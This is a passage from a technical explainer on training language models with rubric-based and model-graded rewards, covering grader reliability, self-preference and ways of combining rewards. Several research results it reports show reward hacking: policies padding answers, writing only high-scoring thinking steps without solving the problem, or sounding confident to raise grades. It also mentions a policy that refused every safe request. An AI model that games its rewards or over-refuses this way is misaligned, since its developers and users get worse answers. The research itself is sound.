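R = [Σ wₖgₖ over positive criteria + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative criteria] / Σ |wₖ|

and always lies between 0 and 1. One side effect is that an answer earns credit for faults it doesn't have. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, a blank answer scores 2/10.

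Rule-based rewards add a weighted sum of the grader's probabilities to the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that ideal responses ranked above flawed ones. They used the grader during training, instead of teaching its judgements to another reward model, partly because the first policy they had trained on human safety data refused every safe request in the test set. That data had too few examples that marked such refusals as bad.

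OpenAI fixed the data before the final comparison. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each response judged that the policy trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and avoided needless refusals 97.0% of the time. The policy trained on human safety labels scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* dates the company's use of the method to the launch of GPT-4.

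Researchers can also use verdicts to select training examples. In Lee and colleagues' method, the policy writes ten answers, a reward model picks the best one, and the policy uses the grader's feedback to write 20 improved versions of it. An answer counts as good only if all three of its ratings are "success". The researchers pair the highest-scoring good answers with random answers from the rest, then train on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no reward model during training. The pairing discards some detail, since an answer with one "moderate" rating is grouped with an answer with three failures.

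After one round, the share of correct facts in the policy's biographies rose from 70.8% to 78.5%, and its accuracy on school-level maths rose from 41.8% to 47.9%. Training on the reward model's preferences alone improved neither. That baseline also lacked the 20 improved versions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from finer grades and how much from better examples.

Cui and colleagues averaged their four scores, so an answer scoring 5, 5, 5 and 1 gets the same result as one scoring four 4s. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the developer wants to weight the criteria, especially if the 1 is for truthfulness.

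### Grading each step

Reasoning is natural to grade in parts, because a solution to a maths problem already comes in steps. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model judges only the final result. Early process reward models learned from human feedback. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and others compared the two kinds of model on MATH, a set of competition problems. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. The process model's choice was correct more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. One likely reason is that a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that look convincing as a whole. The test measured how well the reward models chose between finished solutions, which is easier than providing a reward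 that a policy is trained to maximise.

Choosing between solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number, and the method matters. If a solution has 20 steps that each score 0.98, the minimum is 0.98 but the product is 0.67. Multiplying penalises long solutions, while taking the minimum doesn't account for the number of doubtful steps.

Human step labels are expensive, so Math-Shepherd instead scores each step by how often repeated completions from it reach the correct answer. Suppose the problem is to find how many pens are in 12 boxes of 15, and one step of a solution is 12 × 15 = 170. A model continues from that step eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the known answer, 180. If six of the eight continuations reach 180, the step scores 6/8 = 0.75.

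The step is false, but it gets a high score because most of the continuations corrected the mistake. What the score estimates is

P(correct final answer | the solution so far, the model that completes it)

which is the chance of recovering from this point. It can be low for a step that is perfectly correct. A good first move in a very hard problem might lead to the right answer in only one of eight attempts and score 0.125. A stronger model would probably raise both scores without any change to the steps. A continuation can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and it still counts as a success.

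Comparing a step's success rate with that of the previous step gives a better idea of whether the step did harm. If all eight continuations from the previous step succeeded and only six of eight from this one did, the fall from 1 to 0.75 suggests that something went wrong. But with only eight samples, a fall of that size could easily be chance, since the 95% interval for six successes out of eight is roughly 0.41 to 0.93.

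Maximising the chance of success is reasonable when the aim is a correct final answer. It causes trouble if a developer treats that chance as a label for truth and uses it to train a grader for other work. The method also needs a known final answer, so it can't provide labels for open-ended tasks.

### A model that checks each step as it writes

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained one model to alternate between solving and judging. After each step, the model writes a short justification and a verdict of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The steps are very small, and a typical solution has about 250 of them.

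The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to do this with help from GPT-5. It first wrote solutions to 10,000 problems, and GPT-5 critiqued the steps. Xu and colleagues discarded examples with formatting problems and those where GPT-5 misjudged the final answer, then trained the model on the remaining 5,056.

Reinforcement learning then gave the model one reward for reaching the correct answer and another for judging its final answer correctly. The critique reward is 1 when the model's last verdict, s, equals z and 0 otherwise, where z is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This reward affects only the words of the critiques. If it also affected the solution, training could favour answers that are easy to judge, including obviously wrong ones. A small third reward encouraged the correct format.

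No one checks the model's verdicts on intermediate steps during this stage. Xu and colleagues expected the reward for the last verdict to improve the earlier ones indirectly, and to some extent it did. Judged against GPT-5-mini's labels, the share of wrong steps the model caught rose from 31.6% without the critique reward to 57.3% with it, but the share of correct steps it accepted fell from 93.9% to 85.1%. In one lottery problem, the model rejected an invalid shortcut it had just written. In an astronomy problem, it approved its own claim that 3 megaparsecs is 3,000 parsecs, which is too small by a factor of 1,000.

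The model's average first-attempt accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 41.2% before training to 48.4% after. The same training also rewarded correct answers, so this gain doesn't show that the critiques helped.

A more direct test used the step verdicts as rewards for the reasoning. First-attempt accuracy rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. Xu and colleagues concluded that there was no robust gain. Their formula credited each step with the verdicts on later steps, so a step followed by many approved steps earned more than one followed by few, and some of the reward may have depended on length. This was one experiment with a small model, but it is evidence against assuming that finer self-grades automatically make better rewards.

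### Which of these methods are self-evaluation

| Method | Who or what judges | Relation to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, critiques | The model that wrote the answer | Same model |
| Constitutional AI, comparisons | A pretrained model, or a model trained to be helpful | Related model |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Outside model, usually stronger |
| Rule-based rewards | A large model trained only to be helpful | Close relative, or a much larger model |
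| Reflective feedback | A model trained on GPT-4's feedback | Separate model with the same starting point |
| Rubric rewards in Mahmoud and colleagues' study | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Outside model |
| Human step labels | People | None |
| Math-Shepherd | A program that checks final answers | None |
| Stepwise Think-Critique | The policy | Same model |

Some of these labels need qualifying. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that supplied answers for UltraFeedback, so roughly one in 17 of the answers it graded was its own. Lee and colleagues call their method self-reflection, and the policy does rewrite its own answers, but the feedback comes from a separately trained copy of Llama-2-13b-chat. In Mu and colleagues' study, the relation between policy and grader varies by experiment. The largest policies were about the same size as the grader, while the medium-sized ones took around 0.5%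 as much computing power to train.

Only the critiques in Constitutional AI and the verdicts in Stepwise Think-Critique come from the same model that wrote the work being graded. People wrote the principles for the critiques, and GPT-5 provided the first examples of the verdicts, so neither case shows a model developing its own standards without outside help.

### One answer graded on three criteria

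The boiling-water answer shows how grading by criterion and grading by step work together. It wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, then adds that the boiling point drops and that pasta takes longer to cook.

Suppose the developer gives the grader this answer and a note that water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, so the same heat boils it sooner at the higher altitude. The grader answers each question five times, giving its reasons before each verdict. The verdicts below are invented to show the arithmetic.

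| Criterion | Question | Weight | "Yes" verdicts | Credit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the answer correctly say whether water boils sooner at high altitude? | 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness | Does the answer say that the boiling point falls with altitude? | 3 | 5 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance | Does any sentence fail to help answer the question? | −2 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

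The grader's verdicts on the pasta are split, so the answer gets 60% of the credit for staying on topic. The reward is (0 + 3 + 1.2)/10 = 0.42. A single verdict on relevance would have made it either 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the run.

If the developer leaves out the note about boiling points, a grader that shares the policy's mistake may answer "yes" to the accuracy question all five times, raising the reward to 0.92. Rewording the question as "Does the answer say that water boils sooner at high altitude?" would prevent this if the rubric's writer knows the correct answer.

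The reward of 0.42 affects training only when the algorithm compares it with other rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, which compares several answers to the same prompt. If another answer is "Yes, it boils sooner because the boiling point drops as you climb", it could score 1, and training would make answers like it more likely. If every answer in the group contains the same false sentence and scores 0.42, the model learns nothing from these scores, even though the grader found the mistake every time.

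## Checking whether the model's grades can be trusted

Before training on a model's grades, a developer needs to check their reliability and validity. The developer can test reliability by having the model grade the same answers again and by changing the order of the options. Testing validity requires expert labels, planted errors, and a comparison of how the model grades its own work and other models' work. Current graders usually repeat their verdicts, but they agree with experts much less often.

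### Grading the same work twice

*Rubricon* (2026), a paper on writing rubrics automatically, reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models grade the same items three times. Two runs of the same model disagreed 0% to 9% of the time on yes-or-no medical criteria, and 2% to 25% of the time on news summaries scored from 1 to 5.

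The 0% came from Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0. At that setting a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, so a developer learns very little by repeating a prompt. Using the temperature planned for training, or rewording the question, reveals more.

Reordering catches position effects like the one Awuni and colleagues found. A yes-or-no criterion has no second answer to swap, but when a prompt lists several criteria, the developer can shuffle them. Changing the format of the question is also worth trying, since GPT-3.5's ratings of answers often conflicted with its choices between them.

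A grader that gives every answer 3 out of 4 passes all of these tests. *RubricCraft* (2026) therefore combines regrading with a test of whether the grader can tell apart solutions that really differ. It also runs the same tests on a simple rubric that the same model wrote from the prompt alone. The elaborate rubric is worth using only if it does better than the simple one.

### Seven people against one consistent model

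Suppose people's ratings of an answer are right on average, but each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A model rates every answer 0.4 too high, with no random error at all. The mean squared error of each is

- n human ratings, averaged: 1/n
- any number of model ratings, averaged: 0.4² = 0.16

One model rating is much more accurate than one human rating, which has an error of 1. But averaging the ratings of n people reduces the error to 1/n, so seven people are enough to bring it below 0.16. The model's error would not fall below 0.16 even if the developer ran it a million times and averaged the ratings.

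This assumes that people have no bias in common. If they all rate answers 0.3 too high, their error is 0.09 + 1/n, and it takes 15 of them to beat the model. If their shared bias is 0.4 or more, no number of people is enough.

Biases of about this size do occur. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Morjaria and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 grade 60 short answers by medical students. Without a rubric for the question, it graded 0.37 and 0.47 points higher than people did on a 5-point scale, but the difference disappeared when it had one. The correlation between the model's scores and people's was between 0.60 and 0.73, but this doesn't reveal a constant bias, because adding 0.4 to every grade leaves the correlation unchanged.

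A constant bias is also easy to correct. If one person rates each of 100 answers, the average difference between the model's ratings and the human ratings estimates the bias with a standard error of 0.1. Subtracting this estimate from the model's ratings reduces their mean squared error to about 0.01. Averaging human ratings would require 100 people per answer to achieve the same error.

In training, a constant bias may not need correcting, since an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt cancels it. A bias that varies between answers is more serious. Suppose the model overrates confident answers by 0.8 and rates all others correctly, and half the answers are confident. The average bias is 0.4, but subtracting it leaves the grades of confident answers 0.4 too high and the rest 0.4 too low. Comparing answers doesn't cancel this bias either, and a policy can raise its grades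 by 0.8 by sounding confident.

### Expert labels for each criterion

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, includes model answers that physicians checked against 34 yes-or-no criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of cases, so a grader that always answers "met" would agree with them that often. Macro F1 corrects for this by scoring the grader's "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averaging the two scores. Always answering "met" gets 0.44, and perfect agreement with the physicians gets 1.

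*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did physicians' agreement with each other.

That is a low bar, because any two physicians gave different verdicts on about 22% of cases. The 55% to 75% range presumably uses a stricter measure than raw agreement. Chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.8 for Wu and colleagues' workers on factual errors.

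Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few harsh physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Supplying the missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because missing context accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

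Han and Kim tested newer graders on a sample of the same labels. A majority vote of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.681, even though these models repeated their own verdicts at least 91% of the time. The models ran at low reasoning settings and on a different sample, so this doesn't show that they are worse graders than GPT-4.1. Physician disagreement probably can't explain the whole shortfall, because Han and Kim excluded ties and most HealthBench cases have only two physicians, so the remaining labels were mostly unanimous.

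Performance also depends heavily on which criteria the test includes. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 individual verdicts on whether an answer followed an instruction. They are split into an easy set, on which four models agreed after a closer look, and a hard set, on which the models still disagreed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, was 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored 56%, GPT-5.1 scored 72% and o3 scored 85%. o3's score is less impressive than it looks, because Pan and colleagues used o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to settle the hard labels. People agreed with 85% of a sample of 160 labels from both sets.

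An average over criteria can hide the ones a model grades badly. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested models on student work in economics and medical education by replacing one human rater with a model. Agreement within the group of raters didn't fall for 91 of 103 criteria. The total score smoothed out differences between criteria, so a developer who checked only totals could miss the other 12. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found that a model agreed well with experts when it sorted short answers into two categories, but less well as the rubric added finer distinctions.

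Checking each criterion takes a lot of labels. If a grader is right on 45 of 50 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%. At 50 labels per criterion, a rubric with ten criteria needs 500. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) collected human verdicts on two to six answers to each of 1,000 prompts to choose a grader.

### When graders agree with each other

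Comparing several graders is an easy way to choose which cases people should label. Pan and colleagues had two people label 506 criteria. When four models from different families were unanimous, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they split, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, so human labels are much more useful in the split cases.

Editing a rubric to make graders agree more does not necessarily bring them closer to human experts. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses their five graders disagreed on most, without using any human labels. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely affected agreement among the graders, so choosing the disputed clauses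 mattered.

These results are compatible because an ambiguous clause has several readings, and a rewrite can make every grader use the same one even if the experts meant another. For example, a rewrite that excludes all background information would settle any dispute about the pasta sentence, even if the developer wanted to keep that sentence. Agreement between graders is useful evidence about a verdict, but it is much weaker if someone edited the rubric to produce that agreement.

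### Whether the criteria add up to what people want

Accurate grades can still measure the wrong qualities. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, using about 5,000 computer-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first learned to predict up to 12 attribute scores, then combined them in a weighted sum to predict the same ratings. Most of the attribute scores came from PaLI, a vision-language model, which judged qualities such as brightness and distortion.

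The reward model trained only on overall ratings predicted people's ratings of new images better than the one also trained on attribute scores, which take extra work to collect. But the practical difference may be small. When people compared images chosen by the two kinds of model, they preferred the overall-rating model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

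Collins and colleagues then ran a controlled version in which a decision tree replaced the human ratings. The tree labelled each image good or bad based on PaLI's judgments of whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes now beat one trained on the tree's overall labels. Adding the other attributes helped little, and training only on the others was much worse.

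In the controlled version, PaLI's scores were correct by definition because the tree used them. Fine-grained scores helped when they were accurate and covered the qualities that determined the verdict. The experiment with human ratings can't show which condition failed. PaLI may have misjudged the attributes, people may have cared about different ones, or a weighted sum may have been too simple. A developer can investigate by having experts grade outputs on each criterion, then using those grades to predict people's overall preferences. If the predictions are poor, the problem is in the rubric, and a better grader won't fix it.

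### Planting errors

Expert labels are scarce, but a developer can make as many known errors as needed by changing one thing in a correct answer. For example, the developer could replace "drops" with "rises" in "Yes, it boils sooner because the boiling point drops as you climb". The model's verdict on whether the answer explains that the boiling point falls should then change from yes to no, while its verdict on whether the answer correctly says that water boils sooner should stay the same. If both change, the error in the explanation is affecting the grade for the conclusion.

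Testing a grader on very obvious errors can show that it is broken. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim wrote 30 items, half clearly good and half clearly bad. One medical criterion is met only if the answer asks the user no follow-up questions, and one of the bad answers consisted entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that this answer broke the rule but still marked the criterion as met, so its explanation alone would not have revealed the mistake. GPT-6 Luna also marked the criterion as met, without giving reasons. Criteria phrased as negatives therefore need to be tested with their own planted errors or reworded as positives.

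Tests with planted errors tend to overstate how well a grader will do in use. Pan and colleagues used real model answers because artificial failures may not resemble the ones models make. Planted errors are also usually more common than real ones. Suppose a grader catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If half the test sentences are false, 90% of its flags are correct. If only 5% are false in training, about 32% of its flags are correct, so most penalties fall on true sentences.

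### The grader's own work against other models' work

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own output beyond what the output deserves. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own text. Measuring it is difficult because a strong model's answers may really be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, got round this with criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the grader wrongly marked them as met:

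self-preference ratio = (rate of false credit for the grader's own answers) / (average rate for unrelated models' answers)

If a grader wrongly credits 30 of 100 failures in its own answers and 20 of 100 in other models' answers, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The results for six of the twelve graders were as follows.

| Grader | Instruction-following | Code | Medical answers | Accuracy on code |
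|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 74% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 65% |

GPT-5, the most accurate grader of code, had by far the highest ratio. It seldom credited other models' failures, so a modest rate of false credit for its own could produce a ratio of 20. Developers should look at the two rates as well as the ratio. On instruction-following, only two of the twelve graders had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5 was not one of them. The medical ratios are less certain, because no program can check those criteria and Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five models as the reference.

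A high ratio may mean that the grader is repeating its own mistakes rather than recognising its own style. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when it wrote the code, it may misread the problem again when it grades the code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they controlled for problem difficulty and grader quality, but those controls don't rule out a repeated misreading. To separate the two explanations, a developer could have an unrelated model rewrite the answer in its own style but keep the mistake. If the grader then catches the mistake, style was the problem; otherwise, the grader probably shares the writer's misunderstanding.

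During training every answer comes from the policy, so a bonus that the grader gives to all of its own answers would cancel out when the algorithm compares them. False credit for failures doesn't cancel. If a grader credits 95% of successes and 20% of failures, the average reward for getting a criterion right is 0.75 higher than for getting it wrong. If it credits 30% of failures, the difference shrinks to 0.65. And if the false credit always goes to the same kind of mistake, the reward does not discourage that mistake.

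Graders showed much less self-preference when they judged yes-or-no criteria than when they compared two answers. Taking a majority vote among graders from five model families also reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. More reasoning effort made no difference on instruction-following. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt made self-preference slightly worse than asking about all of them together.

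### Whether judging is easier than producing

Self-grading can improve a model only if the model at least sometimes judges better than it writes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* notes that grading is still hard for language models, even though people assume it is easier than generating.

The assumption clearly holds for some problems. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Judging is also easier when the grader has something the writer lacked, such as a reference article, a known answer or a computer that can run the code.

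It is much less clear that grading is easier than writing when an answer relies on facts recalled from memory, because the grader needs the same knowledge as the writer. Completeness can be as hard to judge as to achieve, because the grader has to work out what a full answer would contain to find what is missing. Predicting whether code passes a test by reading it is also hard, though running it is easy. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 3 4B gave the right verdict on only 46% of the code tests.

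Whether a model catches its own mistake depends largely on where the mistake came from. Some mistakes are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, which the model would usually get right on another attempt. Others come from a false belief or misunderstanding that the model still has when it grades. In a hypothetical set of 100 errors, 40 are slips and 60 come from false beliefs. If the model catches 90% of the slips but only 10% of the false beliefs, it finds 36 + 6 = 42 errors. An unrelated grader that catches 70% of both kinds finds 70, although it is worse at spotting slips. A self-grader could therefore do very well on arithmetic slips and still miss most of the errors that matter.

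The text under review can also mislead the grader. A fluent explanation of why water takes longer to boil gives the model reasons to accept the claim. The developer can have the model answer the question several times without seeing the original answer, then compare the results. This should expose the model's slips, but not its false beliefs.

### Training the grader to tell right from wrong

If a grader fails these checks, the developer can train it. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with two copies of the same small model. One solved maths problems, and the other, the critic, judged each solution and suggested changes. The solver then revised its answer.

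The critic was first rewarded according to whether the revised answer was correct, which made it either too timid or too aggressive. When the reward depended only on a correct final answer, the critic learned to leave most answers alone, including wrong ones. When fixing a wrong answer earned more, the critic also led the solver to abandon correct ones. In both cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, correct or incorrect, and worse at judging the other.

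Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict on the original solution matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, it gets 1 if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict is correct. A penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic helps preserve what it learned.

The critic's verdicts became much more accurate. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of maths problems. The second column, calculated from how often the solver was right, shows the accuracy of a critic that always gives the more common verdict.

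| Problems | Always the same verdict | Critic before reinforcement learning | Critic after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 54.3% | 67.6% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 79.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 68.7% | 78.1% |

On GSM8K, the first critic's accuracy was 79.4%, less than four points better than calling every solution correct. A weak critic can also make the solver less accurate. On AQuA, revising with the first critic's advice lowered the solver's accuracy from 63.4% to 59.4%, while the fully trained critic's advice raised it to 65.7%. On MATH, the trained critic's advice raised the solver's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4%.

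The critic needs known answers only during training. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses human preferences instead, which also cover open-ended tasks. In its method, Critic-RM, Llama-3.1-70B writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score for the answer from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair of answers only if the preferred answer has the higher average score. The model then ranks or summarises the remaining critiques, and the researchers train it to write critiques like these and to predict a reward from both the answer and the critique.

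The version that ranks critiques scored 90.5% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 86.4% for a standard reward model trained on the same preferences. Most of the gain came from safety questions, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to 94.1%, while accuracy on easy chat questions fell slightly. Averaging over 32 critiques at test time raised the overall score only to 91.0%, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors recurred across critiques.

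Results were worse when Yu and colleagues skipped the filtering, especially on difficult chat questions. The filter removes misleading critiques by discarding every pair on which the model's average score contradicts the preference label, but those pairs include the cases where the grader most needs correction. A developer using this method should keep some of the discarded pairs as a test set, since a grader could improve on everything else and still get them wrong.

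## Combining several rewards into one training signal

Even a grader that passes every check gives the developer several scores for each answer, and the training algorithm can only maximise one number. Most developers multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. The weights determine how many true sentences make up for a false one, and whether a long answer scores higher than a short one, even if the developer didn't consider either question when choosing them.

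### A reward for every segment

Wu and colleagues trained their question-answering model on three rewards, for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. The token at position t receives

r(t) = Σₖ wₖRₖ(t) − β log[π(t)/π₀(t)]

Rₖ(t) is the score on criterion k if one of that criterion's segments ends at token t, and 0 otherwise. Each sub-sentence scores +1 or −1 for relevance, and each sentence scores +1 or −1 for accuracy. The whole answer gets one completeness score, which can be any number and is assigned to the last token. The weights wₖ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual drift penalty, with β set to 0.3.

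Most tokens don't end a segment, so their own reward is just the drift penalty. The training algorithm also credits each token with later rewards, giving less weight to more distant ones, so a false sentence lowers the credit for its own tokens the most.

The three sentences in the earlier boiling-water answer contain no commas, so each is a single sub-sentence. Without the drift penalty, the false opening gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for being false, a total of −0.2. The true sentence about the boiling point gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The pasta sentence also gets 0.8 if the relevance model classifies it as relevant. In that case, a completeness score of 1, worth 0.3, brings the answer's total reward to 1.7.

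A correct answer, "It boils sooner because the boiling point drops as you climb", earns 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. The wrong answer scores higher only because it includes a true remark about cooking pasta. Without that remark, it would have earned 0.9.

The sum has no upper limit, because every further sentence that is relevant and true adds 0.8. One such sentence offsets four that are relevant but false, which score −0.2 each. A true sentence that the relevance model marks as irrelevant still adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If a comma splits it into two parts that are both marked irrelevant, the sentence scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so punctuation can change whether padding raises or lowers the sum.

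Adding a sentence probably did increase the reward at the start of training. The relevance model passed 51.3% of the starting model's sub-sentences, and the accuracy model passed 74.9% of its sentences. Another sentence of the same average quality would add about 0.3 × 0.026 + 0.5 × 0.498 ≈ 0.26 to the reward. But with all three rewards, average length only rose from 97 to 102. The drift penalty may have limited the increase, and sentences added to an already adequate answer are likely to be less relevant than average.

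### What each reward was holding back

Wu and colleagues repeated the training with one reward removed at a time. The table gives results on their development set. Relevance and accuracy are the shares of segments that the reward models passed.

| Rewards in training | Average length | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 102 | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 179 | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
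| Without accuracy | 78 | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 94 | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance reward, answers came close to the length limit of 200, because the policy had learned to copy from the reference passages. One answer about the wreck of the cruise ship Costa Concordia gave the total cost twice. Without the accuracy reward, which had added 0.5 for each true sentence, answers became shorter and addressed the question directly, but they often contained invented facts.

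When all three rewards were present, relevance and completeness conflicted. The relevance reward rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Accuracy rose throughout. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a complete answer to an ambiguous question includes background that a strict reader might call irrelevant.

Small changes in the relevance weight had large effects. As the weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, the average answer length on the test set rose from 75 to 99 to 110. Over the same range, accuracy rose from 76% to 86% and relevance fell from 64% to 43%. One likely reason is that a true sentence with two irrelevant parts lowers the total reward by 0.3 at a weight of 0.4 and by 0.1 at 0.3, but raises it by 0.1 at 0.2.

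The reward models behind these results made many mistakes. The relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the accuracy model 77.8% of sentences. Always answering "no error" would have scored about 52% and 68%, respectively, on their training data. The completeness model was correct on 70.9% of pairs of answers.

On 200 test questions, people preferred the resulting policy's answers overall 61 times (30.5%) and the preference-trained policy's answers 49 times (24.5%). A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence for completeness alone is stronger, at 39 wins to 19. So the experiment shows more clearly that the policy improved on completeness, which it was trained on, than that people preferred its answers overall.

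### Removing the payment for length

Averaging the scores over segments is a simple way to stop longer answers from getting higher rewards. The wrong boiling-water answer would then get 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 × (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.17 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness. Its total of 0.77 is well below the correct answer's 1.1. But averaging also reduces the penalty for each error in a long answer. One false sentence among twenty lowers the reward by only 0.05.

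Another method is to reward each sentence for the change it makes. Wu and colleagues did this in their experiment on toxic language, where a sentence's reward was the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the toxicity of the finished text, so the total doesn't depend on the number of sentences. The policy still learned which sentence raised the toxicity. Its average worst-case toxicity was 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a policy that received one score at the end. The method needs a grader that can score unfinished text sensibly, which is easier for toxicity than for completeness.

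*Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum of the rewards for reasoning steps with their minimum. Under a sum, a solution's value depends on how many steps it has. One model trained with a sum learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well, without ever solving the problem. Adding steps can't raise the minimum. In the paper's example, training with the minimum made every step of a wrong solution less likely, with the largest effect on the first incorrect step.

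### When easy criteria pay for a hard one

Even when the number of scores is fixed, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied this in medical advice by changing only how the criteria were combined, not their wording. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and an outside model graded its answers during training. Afterwards, a different model scored each policy on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measured how much of a detailed rubric the answers met. Appropriateness was based on physician-written criteria held out of training, such as whether the answer clearly stated an emergency referral.

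| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must pass | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shorter answers and different weights barely helped, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the drop in appropriateness.

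Grouping criteria changes which ones the policy gains most from improving. Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets them with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a weighted sum, raising any of these by 0.1 adds 0.033 to the expected reward, so the policy may as well work on whichever is easiest. If the policy is rewarded only when it meets all three, and the probabilities are independent, raising the 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, while raising a 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.018.

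Requiring an answer to pass every criterion creates two problems. If the grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, an answer that meets ten criteria will pass all ten checks only about 60% of the time. A policy that rarely passes every criterion also gets little to learn from. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put a prompt's criteria into one group, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers.

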